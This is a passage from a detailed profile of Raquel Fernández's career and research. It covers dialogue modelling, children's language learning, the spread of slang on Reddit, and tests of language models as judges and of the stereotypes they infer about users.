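The draft is old, but the rotation still seems to work the same way. SIGDAT's *2024Q3 Reports* (2024) lists Kai-Wei Chang as vice president-elect, and Chang was vice president in 2025 and president in 2026. Fernández won the December 2024 election and is one year behind Chang. *SIGDAT 2026 Election Results* (Pino, 2026) names her as vice president and Yue Zhang of Westlake University as the new vice president-elect. She should therefore become president in 2027 and be responsible for that year's EMNLP.

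### Helping to run the ILLC

Fernández became the ILLC's vice-director for research in January 2023, succeeding the logician Benedikt Löwe. She had earlier directed its doctoral programme. The institute had reorganised its management in 2021, partly because it had grown, and created two vice-directorships, one for research and one for teaching. Both vice-directors support the scientific director, who has overall responsibility, and belong to a small management team that meets every two weeks and decides on what the ILLC calls "all matters of importance to the institute".

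This is more complicated than at most institutes because the ILLC answers to the deans of two faculties that organise their staff and budgets differently. Its subjects also range from mathematical logic and quantum computing to music.

Fernández still listed vice-director among her titles in May 2025. She has been on leave from academia since April 2026, so she is unlikely to be doing the job now.

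At that time she was also on the board of the Amsterdam unit of ELLIS, a European network of researchers in machine learning and AI. ELLIS still listed her as a Fellow in June 2026. The areas it listed for her were bias and fairness, foundation models (large models that serve as a basis for many applications) and natural language processing, and did not include dialogue, the subject of her chair.

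### Leave at the European Commission

In the announcement on her University of Amsterdam homepage, Fernández described her research scientist job at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre as temporary. The Commission proposes and enforces European Union law, and the centre's researchers provide evidence for policy on subjects from flood risk to artificial intelligence.

She named neither a team nor a project in her announcement. AI Watch lists the centre's recent work on AI, which includes a policy brief on technical standards for the EU's AI Act and a study of bias in widely used image collections. The centre has also advertised a doctoral post on how generative AI affects people's trust in information. Her own group has studied bias and trust, so she would have relevant experience, but this doesn't show that she works on either subject at the centre.

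Fernández added that she would take no new doctoral candidates, master's students or interns "for the next couple of years". In 2025, before the leave, she had already stopped accepting new doctoral students as their main supervisor, although she remained open to co-supervising students through ELLIS. The effect on the group could be considerable, because even the more recent of the students named in 2024 may have finished by the time she returns. Bavaresco started in June 2023, and a Dutch doctorate normally takes about four years. Fernández's year as SIGDAT president is also likely to fall within the leave.

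## How did the research in Amsterdam move from conversation to testing language models?

During her Vidi project on conversations between unequal partners, Fernández still worked mainly on how people talk to each other. She then began using language models to measure human conversation. By 2024 she and her colleagues were testing the models themselves against human behaviour.

### Parents' corrections and missing subjects

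Parents rarely tell a young child that a sentence was ungrammatical, but they often repeat it in a corrected form. For example, a child says "don't want to" and the mother replies "you don't want to?" Researchers disagree about whether children learn from these corrections. Hiller and Fernández (2016) tested this for missing subjects, like the one above, in *A Data-driven Investigation of Corrective Feedback on Subject Omission Errors*.

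They used 1,683 transcripts of 25 English-speaking children, about 1.6 million utterances in all. Two earlier studies had covered 5 and 12 children. The work had four steps:

1. They labelled 2,627 exchanges from four of the children by hand and found 580 corrections. About 30% of these supplied a missing subject, more than for any other error.
2. They built one program to find missing subjects and another to recognise when an adult had corrected them. They tuned both to avoid false alarms. In a small test, 89% of the corrections the second program flagged were real, but it found only 36% of the real ones.
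3. They ran the programs on all the transcripts, which gave 287,309 missing subjects and 31,080 corrections.
4. For pairs of months in each child's life, they calculated how much of the error had disappeared. A child who left out the subject in 20% of utterances at first and 10% later would score (20 − 10) / 20 = 0.5.

Children who received more corrections in the earlier month tended to improve more by the later one (correlation 0.29). This held after Hiller and Fernández controlled for the child's age, vocabulary and sentence length, and for how often the adults themselves left out subjects. Corrections made a significant difference after 7 to 12 months. An earlier study had found no effect on this error after 12 weeks, which may have been too soon.

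The paper won the best paper award at the 2016 Conference on Computational Natural Language Learning. Fernández later told the University of Amsterdam that corrections have a "positive influence" on these errors, which slightly overstates the evidence because nobody assigned parents to correct more or less, and the 2,613 pairs of months all came from the same 25 children. The effect was also modest compared with that of the child's initial error rate. But the second program missed most corrections, so the true effect could be larger.

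### How new words spread

The Vidi project also covered differences in social position. The sociolinguist Lesley Milroy had argued that people with only weak social ties introduce new forms of speech, and that people in close-knit groups then spread them. William Labov had found that popular, well-connected leaders drove change. In *The Road to Success*, Del Tredici and Fernández (2018) compared these ideas with data from 20 forums on the website Reddit, on subjects from baseball to Harry Potter. They followed 1,456 slang terms, such as "idk" ("I don't know"). Many were new to several forums, so there were 7,962 cases of a term being new to a forum.

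They treated two users as connected if they had commented close together in a discussion. The strength of the tie was the share of their other contacts that they had in common:

strength = n / ((a − 1) + (b − 1) − n)

Here a and b are the numbers of contacts the two users have, and n is the number they share. If each has 11 contacts and they share 5, the strength is 5 / (10 + 10 − 5), or about 0.33. Each user's score was the strength of their strongest tie.

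The people who introduced new terms mostly scored between 0.1 and 0.3, but they had many contacts and posted a lot. This partly fits both Milroy, since they did not belong to tight groups, and Labov, since they were central to the forum.

Users with strong ties (0.5 or more) made up only 15–20% of each forum. A single month of use by one of them made little difference, but sustained use did. On the Android forum, the chance that a term would spread further rose from 50% after one month to 81% after six months in a row. For weak-tie users it stayed at about 45%. The pattern was less clear on a forum for the New England Patriots, an American football team, where the figures after four months were 67% and 65%.

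Del Tredici and Fernández also tried to predict which terms would succeed, based only on the tie strength of the people who used them. With three months of data, the average F-score was 0.62, barely above the 0.58 from weighted guessing. It rose to 0.68 with six months and 0.76 with a longer period.

Fernández told the University of Amsterdam that they had confirmed the theory about strong ties "at a large scale". That seems a fair description of the pattern, but it's less clear that strong ties caused the spread. The more people use a word in a given month, the more likely at least one of them has strong ties. So steady use by such people may partly be a sign that the word is already catching on.

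### The plan for DREAM

Fernández won her European Research Council grant, a Consolidator Grant, in the 2018 call. Consolidator Grants normally provide up to €2 million over five years. DREAM stands for "Distributed dynamic REpresentations for diAlogue Management".

In her thesis, Fernández had decided for herself which slots an information state should have. DREAM was to replace this with a neural network that learned its own representations from conversations. These would be "distributed", meaning that the network spreads each piece of information over many numbers instead of keeping it in a labelled slot. Linguistic theory would still guide what the system needed to keep track of. According to the project description on CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, the result would be a dialogue agent that could do two things in particular:

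- track what each speaker had committed to during the conversation
- track the conventions that speakers form with a particular partner, such as a private name for an object.

The ILLC's *ERC Consolidator Grant awarded to Raquel Fernández* called this "a paradigm shift in dialogue modelling".

Fernández explained her reasons in the University of Amsterdam interview, which she gave just after hearing about the grant, probably in late 2018. She said that dialogue systems "memorize some patterns" from conversations but do not really understand or keep track of context. She thought many of the people building them were experts in machine learning with limited knowledge of conversation, and she wanted to add the linguist's perspective.

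### Shorter names for the same picture

People tend to shorten their description of something as they mention it repeatedly. In one conversation, "a white fuzzy dog with a wine glass up to his face" became "the wine glass dog". The short version is a convention between the partners, and it works because they have already agreed on what it refers to.

In *Refer, Reuse, Reduce* (2020), Takmaz, Giulianelli and colleagues tried to reproduce this. Their data came from PhotoBook, a collection of 2,500 online games that Fernández's group had published in 2019. Two players each see six photographs and chat to find out which ones they have in common. Each game has five rounds, and some photographs return, so the players have to describe them again. The researchers extracted 41,340 descriptions and linked those of the same photograph within each game.

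They then trained three programs to write the next description. The first received only the photographs, the second also received the previous description, and the third received both and could also copy words from the description. To check whether these descriptions were useful, the researchers trained a separate program to act as the listener and pick out the right photograph from six. Guessing would succeed about 17% of the time.

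| Source of description | Average length, first mention | Average length, later mentions | Right photograph, first mention | Right photograph, later mentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 11.3 | 8.3 | 80% | 89% |
| Photographs only | 13.7 | 13.6 | 57% | 61% |
| With previous description | 11.3 | 7.2 | 90% | 92% |
| With copying | 10.8 | 7.8 | 81% | 84% |

The program shortened its descriptions only when it was given the earlier one. It then shortened them more than people did and reused many of the same words. Sometimes it formed compounds as people do, turning "lady with basket" into "basket lady".

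The listener did better with the best program's descriptions than with those written by people, but this is little evidence that the program communicated better. The program used only 760 different words in the test, compared with 2,332 for the human players, and stock phrases may be easier for another program to recognise. Repeating the program's first description word for word also led the listener to the right photograph 90% of the time, so the gain from adapting the description was mostly that it looked more human.

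The program also made mistakes. After a player had asked about "headband guy", it wrote "tattoo guy", which suited the photograph but was not the name the partners had been using. Takmaz and colleagues also acknowledged that they had left out the interaction in which partners question and adjust a description together. Fernández had often seen this in her Potsdam puzzle experiment.

### Do speakers spread information evenly?

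Some theories of communication predict that people convey information at a steady rate, to avoid overloading the listener or wasting effort. The less predictable a word is, the more information it carries. A word with a probability of 1 in 2 carries 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1 in 32 carries 5 bits.

Most earlier studies had measured how unpredictable each sentence was on its own. Measured this way, sentences often become less predictable as a text goes on. Researchers took this as evidence for a steady rate of information, assuming that the growing context made up the difference. Giulianelli, Sinclair and Fernández also measured sentences out of context in *Is Information Density Uniform in Task-Oriented Dialogues?* (2021).

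In a paper presented the same month, Giulianelli and Fernández (2021), in *Analysing Human Strategies of Information Transmission as a Function of Discourse Context*, checked the assumption directly. They used GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI had released in 2019, in three steps:

1. Calculate the average number of bits per word when the model sees only the sentence.
2. Calculate it again when the model also sees what came before.
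3. Subtract the second figure from the first. The difference is how much the context helped.

For the second sentence of one newspaper article, the figure was 6.53 bits per word without context and 5.61 with it, a reduction of 0.92. As a check, the researchers gave the model unrelated passages as context, which made sentences harder to predict.

The rate was steady in newspaper articles, as the theory predicts, but fell in both kinds of dialogue. The estimates imply that, for utterances of the same length, one that came ten times further into a conversation carried about 6% less information per word in everyday speech and about 4% less in the PhotoBook games. In PhotoBook, the descriptions became harder to predict on their own, but the help from context grew even faster. That makes sense for a phrase like "the wine glass dog", which is odd in isolation but obvious to the two players.

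The effects are small, and GPT-2 is only a stand-in for a human listener. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that what holds for newspapers also holds for conversation. Giulianelli and Fernández suggested that a better theory would include the speaker's effort and goals, since people often talk for social reasons and don't need to be efficient.

### What became of the agent?

DREAM seems to have produced models of parts of a dialogue agent, but not a complete agent. CORDIS lists 14 publications from 2020 and 2021. Besides the papers above, they include work on changes in word meaning and on using people's eye movements to generate image descriptions. The University of Amsterdam's *Prof. dr. R. (Raquel) Fernández*, which lists her publications up to 2025, includes a 2023 paper by Takmaz and colleagues on adapting descriptions to a particular listener, which is closer to the original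 plan. But neither list has a title about tracking speakers' commitments, which was half of what the agent was meant to do.

The field also changed when OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and anyone could talk to a general-purpose system trained on vast amounts of text. Building a separate agent from a few thousand conversations must have looked much less attractive, and questions about how systems like ChatGPT differ from people became more pressing.

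The idea of learning through conversation returned in a different form. In *Playpen* (2025), Horst, Mazzaccara and colleagues, including Fernández, trained a small existing language model through dialogue games. Imitating good examples improved the model at games it had practised, but it lost some of its other skills. Its improvement was more balanced when it learned from feedback during play.

### Can language models replace human judges?

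Researchers often need people to judge whether a summary is accurate or a chatbot's reply makes sense. This is slow and expensive, so many now ask a language model instead. Discussion at a workshop that Fernández and Pezzelle organised in the Black Forest led to a large test of this practice. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) reports the test. The first version came out in June 2024, and the paper appeared at the ACL's 2025 conference. DREAM paid for part of the work.

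They collected 20 existing sets of human judgements, with over 70,000 items in total, and gave the same tasks to 11 models. These were GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5, two sizes each of Llama 3.1, Mixtral and Command R, and the smaller OLMo, Starling and Mistral. Where possible, the models received the same instructions as the people.

For choices between categories, the researchers measured agreement by kappa, which Fernández had also used to check her labels in London. For ratings on a scale they used correlation. GPT-4o had the best overall results, with an average kappa of 0.28 and an average correlation of 0.50, but the averages hide enormous differences:

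| What GPT-4o judged | Measure | GPT-4o | Individual people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy of summaries | Kappa | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Quality of recipes | Correlation | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| Acceptability of replies in telephone conversations | Correlation | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| Chatbot replies on set topics (categories) | Kappa | 0.05 | 0.58 |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | Kappa | −0.24 | 0.27 |

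The last column estimates how well one person's judgements match those of the whole group. GPT-4o did as well as an individual person on summaries and better on recipes, but on safety it agreed with people less than chance would predict. Some models refused to answer sensitive questions, and the researchers replaced invalid answers with random ones. Random answers would pull a score towards zero, so they don't explain GPT-4o's negative score on safety.

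All the models' judgments matched people's more closely for text written by humans than for text generated by machines. This is a problem because researchers mostly want automatic judges for machine output. The models' judgments also matched those of non-experts more closely than those of experts. Prompting the models to reason step by step did not reliably improve the match.

Bavaresco and colleagues concluded that researchers should check a model against human judgements for each new task before relying on it. They added that agreement does not prove quality, because people and models may share the same biases.

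The scores are for models from 2024 and are a weak guide to how well current ones would do, but the advice is still relevant. In July 2026, *L2-Bench* (2026), a test of how well models can help with language teaching, still compared three newer models as judges with human raters on 48 tasks. DeepSeek V3.2 matched the human raters most closely, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 4.5.

Fernández has also worked on interactive tests. In *Triangulating LLM Progress through Benchmarks, Games, and Cognitive Tests*, Momentè, Suglia and colleagues (2025) found that games such as Taboo separated stronger models from weaker ones better than standard question sets did.

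### What models assume about their users

Fernández's group once hoped that conversational systems would adapt to the people they talked to. In *Raquel Fernández*, an undated University of Amsterdam interview from after she became full professor in August 2022, she described a system that adjusted its style to older or younger users. The system was given the user's age group in advance, and she said a next step would be for it to estimate age from the way someone wrote.

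Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) later showed why such guesses can be a problem. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, they gave language models artificial conversations in which the user mentioned things stereotypical of a social group. They then asked the models questions and examined their internal activity with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to detect information in a network's internal numbers.

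The models inferred the user's group from these stereotypes. For some groups, they kept to that inference even when the user explicitly claimed a different identity. The researchers could largely correct this by using the probe to shift the model's internal state towards the stated identity. Ordinary users can't do this because it requires access to the inside of the model.

### Knowing when to ask

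Clarification questions such as "Who?" had been one of Fernández's main subjects in London. She returned to them in *Asking the Right Question at the Right Time* (Testoni and Fernández, 2024), using dialogue systems that are now mainly of historical interest. She and Testoni found that the systems were not uncertain at the same points where people asked for clarification, so training a system to copy human questions might teach it to ask at the wrong moments. A system that used its own uncertainty to decide when to ask did significantly better at its task.

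A year later, in *RAcQUEt*, Testoni, Plank and Fernández (2025) tested more general models on questions about images where it was unclear what the question referred to. The models were often overconfident and answered without addressing the ambiguity, which sometimes led them to rely on social stereotypes.

Her public comments to the University of Amsterdam in February 2025 fit these findings. She said that the field had seen "an amazing improvement" and that systems now produced very fluent language, but she was concerned that people trusted them without knowing how reliable an answer was. Her group was working on how to measure a model's uncertainty and how the model should express it, and she considered it "very important to give that information to the user".

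Her criticism from 2018 no longer applies to the leading models, which by December 2026 can follow long conversations and use what came earlier to carry out tasks with many steps. Assistants can also now use a phone's camera to answer "what kind of flower is that?", a question she said in the interview after 2022 that an assistant would not understand. Her request from 2025 is harder to settle, because an answer can be fluent and make good use of context without showing how likely it is to be wrong.
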